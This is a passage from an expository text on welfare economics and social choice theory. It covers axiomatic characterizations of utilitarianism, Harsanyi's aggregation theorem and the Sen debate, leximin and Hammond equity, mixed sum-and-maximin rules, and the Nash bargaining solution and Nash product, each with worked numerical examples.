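Eric Maskin showed in 1978 that axioms can also single out the sum of utilities when utility levels are comparable. If there are at least three people, a social welfare ordering that satisfies continuity, anonymity, strong Pareto, separability and invariance for cardinal full comparability must rank utility vectors by their sum.

In Blackorby and colleagues' proof, the first four conditions imply generalized utilitarianism with some continuous increasing g. Invariance then determines g. We may set g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1 without changing the ranking. Multiplying everyone's welfare by any positive b must leave the ranking unchanged, so g has to satisfy g(bu) = g(b)g(u), which rules out exponential functions. Adding any constant to everyone's welfare must also leave the ranking unchanged, so g has to be either a straight line or an exponential function, and only the straight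 line meets both requirements.

Two examples show how the other candidates fail. The sum of square roots ranks (1, 9) and (4, 4) equally, but if we add 16 to every number, it ranks (17, 25) above (20, 20). The ranking by the sum of −2^(−u) stays the same when we add a constant to every number, but it can change when we change the unit. It ranks (1, 1) above (0, 4), but if we divide every number by 10, it ranks (0, 0.4) above (0.1, 0.1).

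Without separability, more rules are possible. One, which underlies the Gini index of inequality, ranks people from best off to worst off and weights their welfare by 1, 3, 5 and so on. The weighted sums are 51 for A, 53 for B and 45 for C, so B comes first. This rule satisfies all of Maskin's other conditions. But if we add a fourth person whose welfare is 20 under both A and B, the scores become 125 and 115, and A moves ahead. If her welfare is 0 under both, B stays ahead.

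An egalitarian may find it reasonable for the ranking of policies to depend on the welfare of people the policies don't affect, since a policy's effect on inequality depends on everybody. Blackorby and colleagues argue against this from two assumptions. The first is only that the ranking should not depend on the welfare of people who are already dead and whom no policy can affect. The second is that two histories are equally good if people's lifetime welfare is the same in both, whatever the dates at which people live. We can then compare any policies using histories in which the unaffected people lived and died before everyone else, so the ranking cannot depend on their welfare either. Full separability follows. To keep the Gini rule, one has to let the welfare of past generations influence present choices, or let birth dates matter in themselves.

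Continuity is needed to exclude leximin, which meets the other conditions.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi took a different approach, starting from choices under risk. His theorem concerns lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes, and it rests on three assumptions.

- Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, the average of her utility over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
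- Society also ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society is indifferent between them too. This is Pareto indifference, applied to lotteries.

The conclusion is that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant. Under strong Pareto, all the weights can be positive.

By Pareto indifference, society's expected utility can depend only on the list of people's expected utilities. If we mix two lotteries in any proportions, each person's expected utility is the average of its values for the two lotteries, weighted by those proportions, and the same is true of society's. So the function from people's expected utilities to society's must preserve these averages, and only a weighted sum plus a constant does this.

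The pair (1, 11) illustrates the theorem if we now read its entries as expected utilities that are comparable between two people. If we also assume anonymity, (11, 1) is equally good. A fair coin that picks between the two is as good as either, because society maximizes expected utility. The coin gives each person an expected utility of 6, as does (6, 6) for certain, so the coin and (6, 6) are equally good by Pareto indifference. Therefore (1, 11) is as good as (6, 6).

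Blackorby and colleagues connect this result to d'Aspremont and Gevers's earlier one. Suppose a fair coin is tossed. On heads, one policy leads to utilities of (1, 11) and its rival to (5, 7), while on tails both lead to the same outcome. If society maximizes expected utility, the outcome on tails cannot affect the ranking of the two policies. If tails gives (0, 0), people's expected utilities are (0.5, 5.5) under the first policy and (2.5, 3.5) under the second. If tails gives (20, 0), they are (10.5, 5.5) and (12.5, 3.5). The ranking must be the same in both cases, so adding 10 to person 1's expected utility under both policies cannot change it. d'Aspremont and Gevers assumed this invariance, but here it follows from expected utility maximization, even if levels of welfare are fully comparable.

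Harsanyi had also offered an argument in 1953 based on what an impartial observer would choose if she had an equal chance of being each member of society. If she maximizes expected utility, she chooses the option with the highest average utility, which for a fixed population also has the highest total.

### Whether these utilities measure welfare

Sen accepted the mathematics of the aggregation theorem but denied that it supports utilitarianism. The theorem uses von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which come only from a person's ranking of lotteries and may not measure how well off she is.

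Suppose that the numbers in the table of three policies do measure welfare, and that each person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is the base-2 logarithm of her welfare. She is then indifferent between a welfare of 4 for certain and an even chance of 1 and 16. Everyone obeys expected utility theory, so Harsanyi's theorem applies, and with equal weights society ranks the policies by the sum of the logarithms. This gives the ranking B, A, C, whereas the utilitarian ranking, by total welfare, is A, B, C.

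Sen therefore called the result "primarily a representation theorem", as quoted in Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015). *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, their paper, distinguishes this point from one that John Weymark added in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991). Expected utility theory starts from a ranking of lotteries, and we represent the ranking by an expected value for convenience. We could equally represent it by the cube of that value. Society's utility would then no longer be linear in individual utilities, although nobody's preferences had changed. On this view the linear form has no ethical meaning.

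Harsanyi saw no point in refusing to call these utilities welfare if society must maximize a weighted sum of them anyway. He described the refusal as a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Sen thought that we can judge the size of a person's gains by introspection, without looking at her choices between gambles, and that the two methods need not give the same result.

The weights are a separate problem because they depend on how each person's utility is scaled. Doubling all of person 1's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities leaves her preferences the same but halves the weight she needs in the sum. Equal weights therefore mean nothing without a common scale. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes the same point about a later version of the theorem. Greaves concedes that Harsanyi established at most *weighted* utilitarianism. Blackorby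 and colleagues get equal weights by imposing anonymity and assuming that the profile contains comparable measures of welfare.

They also show how much depends on equating welfare with von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Suppose each person still ranks lotteries by expected utility, but her welfare may be any increasing function of her von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Then no single welfare ordering satisfies anonymity and weak Pareto and also makes society an expected-utility maximizer in every profile. If we fix the relation between welfare and utility, a rule exists again, but it is generalized utilitarian, like the sum of logarithms above.

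### Replies to Sen and Weymark

One reply adds an axiom that links gambles to gains. Under this axiom, someone prefers an even chance of x or y to an even chance of z or w exactly when her gain from z to x is greater than her gain from y to w. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility then measures the size of her gains, as utilitarianism requires. Fleurbaey and Mongin object that this comes too close to assuming the conclusion, and that most economists do not recognize a preference between gains. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, considers a reply by John Broome and Mathias Risse that uses measurement theory. He grants that they identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but finds their proposal normatively inadequate.

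Greaves argues that Sen's question has no substantive answer. Before decision theory, she suggests, words like "well-being" did not refer to one precise quantity. People could often say which of two lives was better for someone, but there were several ways to turn such rankings into a scale on which differences have a size. Harsanyi chose one such scale and asked whether utilitarianism was true on it, which in her view was the only coherent question to ask. Suppose two observers both rank the policies B, A, C, but the first adds up utilities and the second adds up the logarithms of what the second calls welfare. If Greaves is right, they may disagree only about the meaning of a word. Sen's position still holds if introspection does fix a scale of its own.

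Fleurbaey and Mongin try to answer Sen on his own terms. They introduce an observer who is already a classical utilitarian and ranks riskless outcomes by a sum of welfare numbers. These numbers do not come from anyone's choices between lotteries. Fleurbaey and Mongin then assume that she can extend her ranking to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. It follows that her welfare numbers must be von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, up to a change of zero and unit.

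The logarithmic example shows why. The observer ranks (1, 16), (16, 1) and (8.5, 8.5) equally because they have the same total. If she maximizes expected utility, she must also rank a fair coin toss between the first two equal to (8.5, 8.5). But each person is indifferent between this coin toss and a welfare of 4 for certain, so by Pareto indifference the coin toss is as good as (4, 4). She would then have to rank (8.5, 8.5) and (4, 4) equally, which contradicts utilitarianism because their totals differ. The general proof uses the same conflict. The observer's ranking of sure outcomes must be represented both by a sum of welfare numbers and by a weighted sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. If people's interests are diverse enough, this is possible only if one set of numbers is a linear function of the other.

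Harsanyi's theorem implies that any other observer who accepts his conditions must then use a weighted sum of the same welfare numbers, even if she had no prior sympathy for utilitarianism.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the utilitarian observer can satisfy Harsanyi's conditions. A critic who believes that people's utilities are logarithms of their welfare will deny this. Fleurbaey and Mongin answer that Harsanyi could not consistently make this objection, and that they know of no utilitarian who would. They expect more serious objections from people who reject the conditions themselves.

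### Fairness and other attitudes to risk

Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the requirement that society maximize expected utility. His objection concerns the choice between giving two people (1, 11) for certain and tossing a coin to pick between (1, 11) and (11, 1). If the two outcomes are equally good, expected utility theory implies that the coin toss is no better than the certain outcome. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives both people a chance at 11, and Sen agreed. Blackorby and colleagues describe the type of rule Diamond and Sen had in mind, which applies an inequality-averse formula to people's expected utilities. Such a rule satisfies the Pareto condition, but society no longer maximizes expected utility.

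Other critics reject the Pareto condition. A coin that gives (1, 1) on heads and (11, 11) on tails offers each person the same gamble as Diamond's coin, so Pareto indifference ranks the two coins equally. Someone who values equality in itself will prefer the new coin, because it never leaves one person worse off than the other. The condition also becomes doubtful when people disagree about probabilities. If their beliefs can differ, assumptions like Harsanyi's lead to impossibility theorems.

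Some later work keeps Harsanyi's approach but assumes less of expected utility theory. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) drops the axiom that every pair of lotteries is comparable and the axiom that rules out infinitely large differences in value. The social ranking still follows expected total utility, but a person's utility may be a list of numbers instead of a single number.

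The coin argument needs even less of the theory. Suppose that everyone has the same attitude to risk and, for whatever reason, treats an even chance of 1 and 11 as equivalent to 4 for certain. Suppose also that society regards a lottery between equally good outcomes as just as good as each of them. Then (1, 11) is as good as the coin toss, which is as good as (4, 4). In general, society has to rank distributions as an individual would rank an equal chance of each place in them. This gives the sum if individuals maximize expected welfare, but a rule that depends only on the welfare of the worst off if they consider only their own worst possible outcome. So without expected utility theory, the argument still supports Harsanyi's impartiality but no longer establishes the sum.

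### The distribution of welfare and the distribution of income

An old complaint about the utilitarian sum, made by both Sen and the philosopher John Rawls, is that it ignores distribution. It ranks (1, 11) and (6, 6) equally, and (1, 11.1) above both.

The usual reply is that a rule indifferent to the distribution of welfare need not be indifferent to the distribution of income, because an extra dollar normally does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Suppose two people have 100 units of income between them and each person's welfare is the square root of her income. An equal split gives a total welfare of about 14.1, a split of 80 to 20 gives 13.4, and giving everything to one person gives 10. d'Aspremont and Gevers point out that, when income is being divided, diminishing marginal utility guarantees equal incomes for people who differ only in their names. Utilitarians can add that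 our dislike of (1, 11) may come from thinking of the numbers as incomes, when they are welfare levels that already reflect the greater value of money to the poor.

The reply depends on people being alike. Suppose that person 2 has a disability and gets half as much welfare as person 1 from any income, so that his welfare is half the square root of his income. An equal split now gives welfare of about 7.1 and 3.5, a total of 10.6. The sum is highest when person 1 receives 80 and person 2 receives 20, which gives welfare of 8.9 and 2.2, a total of about 11.2. Maximizing the sum takes income from person 2, who was already worse off, because person 1 gains more welfare from it than person 2 loses. Equal welfare would require the opposite split, with 20 for person 1 and 80 for person 2.

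Maximizing the sum of welfare does not always work against people with special needs. If a wheelchair cost 10 units and raised person 2's welfare by 5, the highest possible total would rise from 11.2 to about 15.6. Utilitarians would buy it because of how much he gains from the resources, not because of how badly off he is. d'Aspremont asks whether the bigger share of a cake should go to the person who likes cake most or to the hungrier one. Utilitarians would give it to whoever gets more welfare from it.

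A utilitarian planner who does not know which of the two people has the disability should still divide the income equally. If each is equally likely to have it, each person's expected welfare is three quarters of the square root of his or her income, and the total is highest when the incomes are equal. But a planner can often see who has a disability, and then this argument for equality fails. A rule that gives person 2 more than half the income must consider something besides the size of people's gains, most obviously that he is worse off.

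## Maximin, leximin and comparisons of levels

*Maximin* is the simplest rule that does this. It ranks alternatives by the welfare of the worst-off person, whoever that is. Here it chooses the split that makes their welfare equal, because any other split leaves one of them worse off.

Maximin violates strong Pareto, as the tie between (5, 5, 5) and (5, 9, 9) showed, so a planner who follows it has no reason to benefit better-off people even when doing so would make nobody worse off. Leximin avoids this defect because, when the worst off are tied, it compares the next worst off.

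### Hammond's equity axiom

In 1976 Peter Hammond proposed a condition on conflicts between two people. Suppose that alternatives x and y differ in welfare only for persons 1 and 2, and that person 1 is worse off than person 2 in both. If person 1 is better off in x than in y, and person 2 is better off in y than in x, then x is at least as good as y. In terms of welfare vectors, u is at least as good as v whenever v₁ < u₁ < u₂ < v₂ and everyone else has the same welfare in both.

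The Pigou–Dalton principle also favors person 1 in some conflicts, but only if her gain equals person 2's loss, as in a move from (1, 11) to (2, 10). *Hammond equity* supports even a move from (1, 11) to (2, 3), where she gains 1 and he loses 8. In their 2002 survey, d'Aspremont and Gevers point out that her gain can be arbitrarily small, which they call controversial.

In 1977 d'Aspremont and Gevers stated the main theorem. A social welfare functional is leximin if and only if it satisfies independence, strong Pareto, anonymity and a slightly stronger version of Hammond equity, in which u must be strictly better than v. They took the proof from Hammond, who acknowledged a debt to Steven Strasnick. The proof for two people is short and needs only the weaker version of Hammond equity. By anonymity, we can write the lower number first in both vectors.

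1. If the lower numbers are equal, strong Pareto favors the vector with the larger second number. If those are equal too, the vectors are identical.
2. If one vector has the higher first number and its second number is at least as high, strong Pareto favors it again.
3. The remaining case is a conflict, such as (5, 6) against (1, 11). Choose a vector that is a little worse than (5, 6) for both people, such as (4, 5). By Hammond equity (4, 5) is at least as good as (1, 11), because 1 < 4 < 5 < 11. By strong Pareto (5, 6) is better than (4, 5). So (5, 6) is better than (1, 11).

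In each case the result is the leximin ranking. For larger groups we apply the axiom to one pair of people at a time. To show that policy C, (5, 5, 5), is better than policy A, (1, 10, 16), we start from A. First, person 1 gains 1 while person 2 loses 5, which gives (2, 5, 16). Then person 1 gains another 1 while person 3 loses 11.5, which gives (3, 5, 4.5). Each vector is at least as good as the one before it, and C is better than the last one by strong Pareto.

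The axiom therefore also has consequences for conflicts among more than two people. If a million better-off people stand to lose, we can divide the worst-off person's gain into a million parts and match each part with one person's loss. By transitivity, her gain outweighs all the losses together.

The theorem needs no invariance axiom. Even if a profile contains reliable information about the size of everyone's gains, a rule that meets these conditions cannot use it. Anyone who rejects leximin for this reason has to reject Hammond equity, because the utilitarian sum also satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto and independence.

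Since leximin violates continuity, no continuous rule satisfies Hammond equity, strong Pareto and anonymity together. Maximin satisfies continuity and Hammond equity but violates strong Pareto.

### From level comparability to leximin

d'Aspremont and Gevers also reached leximin without assuming Hammond equity, by restricting the information. Suppose that a functional satisfies independence, strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and invariance for level comparability. They proved that it must then favor the worse-off person in every two-person conflict of the kind Hammond described, or the better-off person in every one.

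Two conflicts show why. In the first, the choice is between (4, 8) and (1, 10), so choosing (4, 8) gives the worse-off person 3 more and the better-off person 2 less. In the second, the choice is between (2, 3) and (1, 100), so choosing (2, 3) gives a gain of 1 and a loss of 97. Some increasing function maps 1, 4, 8, 10 to 1, 2, 3, 100, and level comparability permits us to apply it to everyone, so the rule must decide both conflicts the same way. Separability lets us ignore other people's welfare, and anonymity lets us ignore who the two people are.

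The rule cannot treat the two sides as equal either. If (4, 8) were exactly as good as (1, 10), then (3, 8) would be too, since 1, 3, 8, 10 are in the same order as 1, 4, 8, 10. But then (4, 8) and (3, 8) would be equally good, which violates strong Pareto.

The rule is leximin if it always favors the worse-off person and *leximax* if it always favors the better-off person. Leximax compares the best-off people first and moves down when they are tied. Minimal equity excludes leximax, which leaves leximin.

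The result is so extreme because the rule has too little information. Minimal equity is such a weak condition that it can hardly be the reason. A moderate rule would favor the worse-off person unless the other person's loss was much larger than her gain, but "much larger" has no meaning under level comparability, so the rule has to take the same side in every conflict. Someone who believes that we can compare gains therefore has no reason to accept the argument, even if she cares a great deal about equality.

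Blackorby and Bossert also consider continuity in place of separability. They report that a social welfare ordering satisfies anonymity, weak Pareto, continuity and invariance for level comparability if and only if it ranks welfare distributions by the welfare of whoever is in one fixed position. This position may be the worst off, as in maximin, but it may also be the best off or the median.

The proof for three people starts from policy A, (1, 10, 16). By continuity and weak Pareto, A is exactly as good as some vector (c, c, c). Suppose c were 12. An increasing function can leave 1, 10 and 16 unchanged and turn 12 into 13, so A would also be exactly as good as (13, 13, 13), which is impossible because (13, 13, 13) is better than (12, 12, 12). The same argument excludes every number except 1, 10 and 16. If c is 10, the middle rank determines how good A is, and the same is true for every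 other vector of three different numbers, since an increasing function can turn 1, 10, 16 into any of them. Continuity extends this to vectors with ties.

The median rule ranks the three policies in the order A, B, C, because their medians are 10, 8 and 5. Minimal equity excludes only rule by the best off, so to single out maximin we need something closer to Hammond equity. Hammond equity ranks (2, 9, 16) above (1, 10, 16), whereas the median rule ranks them the other way round.

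### When gains are comparable as well

A planner who uses leximin needs to know only who is better off than whom, but d'Aspremont and Gevers did not think this was a real advantage. In their view, once a planner can compare people at all, the natural assumption is cardinal full comparability, which lets her compare both levels and gains. They ended their 1977 paper by asking which rules would remain under that assumption.

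Gevers and Deschamps (1978), in *Leximin and utilitarian rules*, showed that with at least three people, a social welfare ordering that satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto, minimal equity, separability and invariance for cardinal full comparability is either leximin or *weakly utilitarian*. A weakly utilitarian ordering always ranks the vector with the larger sum higher, but it need not treat vectors with equal sums as equally good. For example, if it breaks such ties by leximin, it ranks (6, 6) above (1, 11) but still ranks (1, 11.1) above both.

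The theorem rules out any compromise between leximin and the sum. The full proof is long, but an example shows why. With two people, the survey by d’Aspremont and Gevers implies that a continuous, anonymous rule of this kind trades gains against losses at a fixed rate. Suppose that a gain of 1 for the worse-off person exactly offsets a loss of 2 for the better-off person. Separability implies that this rate holds for any two members of a larger group. Trading between the first and third people then makes (0, 10, 20) exactly as good as (1, 10, 18). Trading between the first and second people makes it as good as (1, 8, 20), and trading between the second and third makes that as good as (1, 10, 16). The rule must therefore be indifferent between (1, 10, 18) and (1, 10, 16), even though the first is better for the third person and worse for no one.

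1. Person 1 gains 1 and person 2 loses 2. The result, (1, 8, 20), is exactly as good.
2. Person 2 gains 2 and person 3 loses 4. The result, (1, 10, 16), is exactly as good too.
3. Go back to (0, 10, 20), and let person 1 gain 1 while person 3 loses 2. The result, (1, 10, 18), is also exactly as good.

So (1, 10, 16) and (1, 10, 18) are equally good, which contradicts strong Pareto. The rate between persons 1 and 3 is 2 if we trade directly, but 2 × 2 = 4 if we trade through person 2. For the two to agree, the rate must equal its own square, and the only positive number that does is 1, which gives the sum. Leximin avoids the problem because no loss to the better-off person, however large, offsets a gain to the worse-off person. Adding continuity excludes leximin and the special ways of breaking ties, which gives Maskin's theorem again.

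### A small gain against many large losses

Suppose one person has a welfare of 10 and a million others have 100. A policy would raise the one person to 10.001 and reduce everyone else to 11. Leximin ranks the policy above the status quo, although total welfare would fall by about 89 million. If the policy left one of the million at 9.999 instead of 11, leximin would rank it below the status quo.

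One could defend leximin by denying that the example makes sense. Under level comparability, an increasing function could turn 10, 10.001, 11 and 100 into 0, 80, 81 and 82. The one person then gains 80 and each of the others loses 1. If only levels are comparable, both sets of numbers represent the same facts, and nobody can call the gain small or the losses large. But then we would also have to deny that curing someone of a fatal disease does her more good than curing someone else of a cold. Most people who find leximin attractive would rather admit that the gain is small and say that it should still take priority over the losses.

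Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, raised this objection against Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls had argued that people choosing principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position or talents, would choose the *difference principle*, which judges institutions by how well the least advantaged do under them. Harsanyi thought that they should instead maximize expected utility, as in his impartial observer argument.

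Harsanyi first criticized maximin as a rule for individual decisions. In his example, someone in New York can choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago, but she would have to fly to Chicago, and the plane might crash. Maximin compares only the worst possible outcomes, so she must stay in New York however unlikely a crash is, and by the same reasoning she could never cross a street.

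Rawls (1974) replied in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* that the maximin criterion for distribution and the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things", and he gave reasons for the criterion that do not depend on the rule. If those reasons are good, the example of the two jobs does not affect his view of justice. Arrow also questioned how Rawls got from his general theory to maximin for the distribution of goods.

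The criterion and the rule can still be linked formally. Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos (2023), in *A Story of Consistency*, consider two colleagues who will work in a laboratory or a café and whose welfare in each place depends on the weather. Suppose a method of choosing picks the laboratory if it is sunny and also if it rains. If the colleagues agree on the probability of rain, the method should also pick the laboratory when applied to their expected utilities. Together with anonymity, continuity, a weak Pareto condition and the requirement that the method always pick something, this leaves only the method that picks the place with the largest sum of utilities. If the colleagues have no probabilities and each judges a place by their welfare there in the worse weather, the corresponding requirement leaves only maximin. If they disagree about the probabilities, no method meets all the conditions.

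Harsanyi's other examples concern distribution and do not depend on a theory of choice under uncertainty.

- Two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. Patient A is otherwise healthy. Patient B has terminal cancer, and the drug would give him a few more months.
- Society can spend a surplus on advanced mathematics for someone with exceptional talent and a passion for the subject, or on training that would bring a slight benefit to someone with a severe intellectual disability.
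- A very expensive treatment would slightly improve the condition of one disabled person, but society could pay for it only by denying higher education to some of its most brilliant members.

Harsanyi thought that the difference principle favors the cancer patient and the disabled person in his examples, and that common sense agrees with utilitarianism in rejecting this. The example of the two patients is less clear than he supposed. If we count only welfare from now on, and assign 0 to immediate death, 1 to a few months of life and 40 to recovery, treating A gives (40, 0) and treating B gives (0, 1). The worst off person gets 0 either way, so leximin compares the better off and favors treating A. To get Harsanyi's result, we have to regard B as worse off even if he gets the drug and A dies, perhaps because we are comparing whole lives. The other two examples do not have this problem, because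 the disabled person is worse off whatever society decides.

According to Harsanyi, Rawls accepted implications of this kind because he thought sacrificing one person's interests for a greater total treats that person merely as a means. Harsanyi replied that this phrase, which comes from Immanuel Kant, normally refers to using someone's body or abilities, not to denying him resources to which he has no prior claim. And if refusing to help B with a minor need did treat him merely as a means, refusing to help A with a major one would do so even more.

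Rawls also answered that "Maximin is a macro not a micro principle", meaning that it applies to the institutions of a whole society, not to a doctor's treatment of patients. Harsanyi called this "a singularly inept defense", because a health service has to decide whether to give priority to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, and this affects hundreds of thousands of people.

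Rawls's choice of measure gives him a better answer to the medical example. His principle compares people's shares of primary goods, such as income and wealth, rather than their welfare, so two equally rich patients count as equally well placed. Harsanyi's examples are therefore stronger objections to leximin applied to welfare than to Rawls's own principle.

Rawls later defended the difference principle by appeal to reciprocity. Otsuka (2025) explains in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* that Rawls measured each person's advantage from an equal division of income and wealth, not from present holdings, which luck and past injustice have shaped.

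Suppose that the numbers in the example of the million are incomes, and that an equal division would give everyone 10. The policy that gives one person 10.001 and the others 11 benefits everybody, while the one that gives the others 100 leaves one person with no gain. This is a reason to prefer the first policy. But a third policy that gave one person 10.0005 and the others 100 would also benefit everybody. The difference principle ranks the first policy above the third, and reciprocity in this sense does not explain why.

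Harsanyi saw a practical use for maximin. An economist looking for the best income tax needs fewer detailed comparisons of utility if she aims to make the worst off as well off as possible. A utilitarian can treat her result as an approximation. If she recommends a top marginal rate of 50 per cent, the utilitarian rate should be no higher, and perhaps a little lower.

*Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* describes the debate as ending in a standoff. The argument for maximin is not compelling, but Rawls's challenge shows that simple addition is only one of many functions that morality might require us to maximize.

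### Between the sum and the worst off

Rejecting leximin because of small gains leads to a similar difficulty. Suppose we can either raise one person's welfare from 1 to 2 or raise the welfare of each of n people from 10 to 10.01. The sum of welfare favors the n people when n exceeds 100, the sum of square roots when n exceeds 262, and the sum of −1/u, which gives more weight to the badly off, when n exceeds 5,005. Under any generalized utilitarian rule that uses the same g for groups of every size, enough tiny gains will outweigh the one person's gain. Someone who finds this as unacceptable as leximin's ranking in the case of the million has to give up the common g or one of the conditions, such as separability, that lead to generalized utilitarianism.

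*Rawls versus Bentham* uses axioms to compare the two sides. Suppose income is divided between two people, and one would be worse off than the other at every level of income, like the person with a disability in the earlier example. The weak equity axiom requires that this person get more income than the other, and the utilitarian sum can violate it. Maximin and leximin can violate a joint transfer axiom, which permits some trade-offs between two transfers. Some rules satisfy both axioms and a third about single transfers.

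Recent work has studied rules that mix the sum with maximin. Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos report that Thibault Gajdos and Feriel Kandil characterized a rule of this type in 2008 under cardinal full comparability, and that Walter Bossert and Kohei Kamaga studied such mixtures in 2020. For a fixed group, the rule can be written as t times the lowest welfare plus (1 − t) times the average, where t lies between 0 and 1. Policies A, B and C have averages of 9, 7 and 5 and minimums of 1, 4 and 5. A ranks first if t is below 0.4, B if t is between 0.4 and two thirds, and C if t is higher.

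A mixture with the same t for groups of every size can avoid both difficulties. With t = 0.1, the worst-off person's gain in the example of the million adds only 0.0001 to the score, while the fall in the average subtracts about 80, so the policy lowers the score. In the other example, raising the one person from 1 to 2 adds at least 0.1, while raising everyone else from 10 to 10.01 adds less than 0.009 however many people there are, so helping the one person gives the higher score.

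These rules violate separability, so the theorem of Gevers and Deschamps does not apply to them. They give extra weight only to the lowest welfare number in the vector. If the population also contains someone with a welfare of 0 whom the choice does not affect, the minimum is 0 under both options and only the average matters. The rules then favor the larger group over the person with a welfare of 1 once that group has more than 100 members, just as the sum does.

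## The Nash product and ratios from a fixed zero

The Nash product depends only on the factor by which each person's own welfare changes, so unlike the rules in the last two sections, it doesn't compare levels or gains of welfare between people. These factors are defined only if welfare has a zero, and the ranking depends heavily on where we put it.

### Nash's bargaining problem

The Nash product first appeared in *The Bargaining Problem*, in which John Nash (1950) tried to work out what two people should each expect from a deal when they can gain by cooperating in more than one way. He represented their preferences by von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which have an arbitrary zero and unit. He then set both people's utilities to zero at the outcome where they do not cooperate, which leaves only their units arbitrary.

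He then set three conditions on the solution.

- No available agreement is better for both people.
- If we remove other agreements but keep the solution, it remains the solution.
- If the available utilities are symmetric between the two people, they receive equal utility.

The only agreement that satisfies these conditions is the one with the largest product of utilities. The proof assumes that the two can also agree on lotteries.

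1. Choose each person's unit so that the agreement with the largest product gives (1, 1).
2. No available agreement now has a sum above 2. If one did, a lottery that gave it a small probability and (1, 1) the rest would have a product above 1.
3. Draw a square that contains all the available pairs of utilities, is symmetric between the two people and has one side on the line where the sum is 2. If every point in the square were available, the first and third conditions would select (1, 1).
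4. Now remove the points that are not really available. By the second condition, (1, 1) is still the solution.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack can barter but have no money. Each person's utility for a set of goods is the sum of the numbers below.

| Good | Owner | Utility to Bill | Utility to Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
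| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

In the solution, Bill gives Jack everything except the box, and Jack gives Bill everything except the hat. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product is 60. If Bill kept the ball, Bill would gain 14 and Jack 4. The sum would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall to 56, because Bill's gain would grow by a sixth while Jack's shrank by a fifth.

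If we multiply all of Jack's numbers by 5, every product becomes five times as large and the solution stays the same. But in the agreement with the largest sum, Bill would now give up all five of his goods for the pen alone, which would leave him worse off than not trading.

Nash's solution selects one agreement and does not rank the others. It depends on what each person would get without an agreement. Suppose two people can divide 100 units of money, each one's utility is the amount she receives, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree. The product of their gains is largest when they split the money equally. If person 1 would instead receive 40 without an agreement, the product becomes (x − 40)(100 − x), where x is her share, and the solution gives her 70. This may be a good prediction of how two skilled bargainers would settle, but it is harder to defend as a judgment of fairness,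 since person 1 gets more only because she would have received more than person 2 without an agreement.

### An origin that is bad for everyone

Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, turned the solution into a rule that ranks alternatives by the product of people's gains over an "origin", an alternative that is one of the worst for everybody in society. They suggest imagining that "all the members of the society die", in a passage that Gonczarowski and Segev (2026) quote in *Quantifying Inefficiency*. If receiving nothing is the origin in the example of the 100 units, the best division is equal, whatever person 1 would have received without an agreement.

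This rule does not depend on anyone's zero or unit. Adding a constant to a person's utilities does not change her gain over the origin, and changing her unit multiplies every product by the same number. The rule therefore needs only cardinal non-comparability, under which dictatorship seemed to be the only possible rule. It escapes that result by violating independence, because its ranking of two alternatives depends on people's utilities in a third, the origin. The earlier argument that relaxing independence makes no difference does not apply, since it assumed that the ranking of any three alternatives depends only on welfare in those three. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) uses a weaker condition that permits dependence on a single reference outcome.

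We can also give the origin a utility of 0 for everyone. Welfare is then measured on a ratio scale with a separate unit for each person, and independence holds again. Either way, we have to assume that one state is a suitable zero for everybody, which is a weak comparison between people.

Choices between gambles can supply the ratios. Suppose the numbers in the three-policy example are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities measured from the origin. Person 1 is then indifferent between A for certain and a gamble that gives B with probability 1/4 and the origin with probability 3/4, so B is four times as good for her as A. Person 2 is indifferent between B for certain and a 4/5 chance of A, and person 3 between B for certain and a 9/16 chance of A, with the origin as the other outcome in both cases. From these three probabilities, a planner can calculate the factors 4, 4/5 and 9/16, which multiply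 to 1.8, so B ranks above A. Sen's doubt about whether such utilities measure welfare also applies here.

### Why only the product is left

Suppose welfare is always positive and a social welfare ordering satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto and invariance to separate rescalings of each person's welfare. d'Aspremont and Gevers show that the ordering must rank alternatives by the product of individual welfares, by applying the result for the sum to the logarithms of welfare.

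The logarithm of a person's welfare can be any real number. If we replace each person's welfare with its logarithm, separate rescalings of welfare become separate additions, as we saw with translation scales. Anonymity and strong Pareto still hold, because the logarithm is increasing and the same for everyone. The ordering must therefore rank by the sum of logarithms, which is the same as ranking by the product of welfares.

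We can also use the argument for the sum directly, replacing subtraction with division. Let A be (1, 10, 16) and B be (4, 8, 9).

1. In each position, divide both vectors by the smaller number. This gives (1, 1.25, 1.78) for A and (4, 1, 1) for B. By invariance, they compare as before.
2. Reorder B as (1, 1, 4), which anonymity allows, and divide again. A becomes (1, 1.25, 1) and B becomes (1, 1, 2.25).
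3. Reorder A as (1, 1, 1.25). B is now better for one person and worse for no one, so by strong Pareto it is better.

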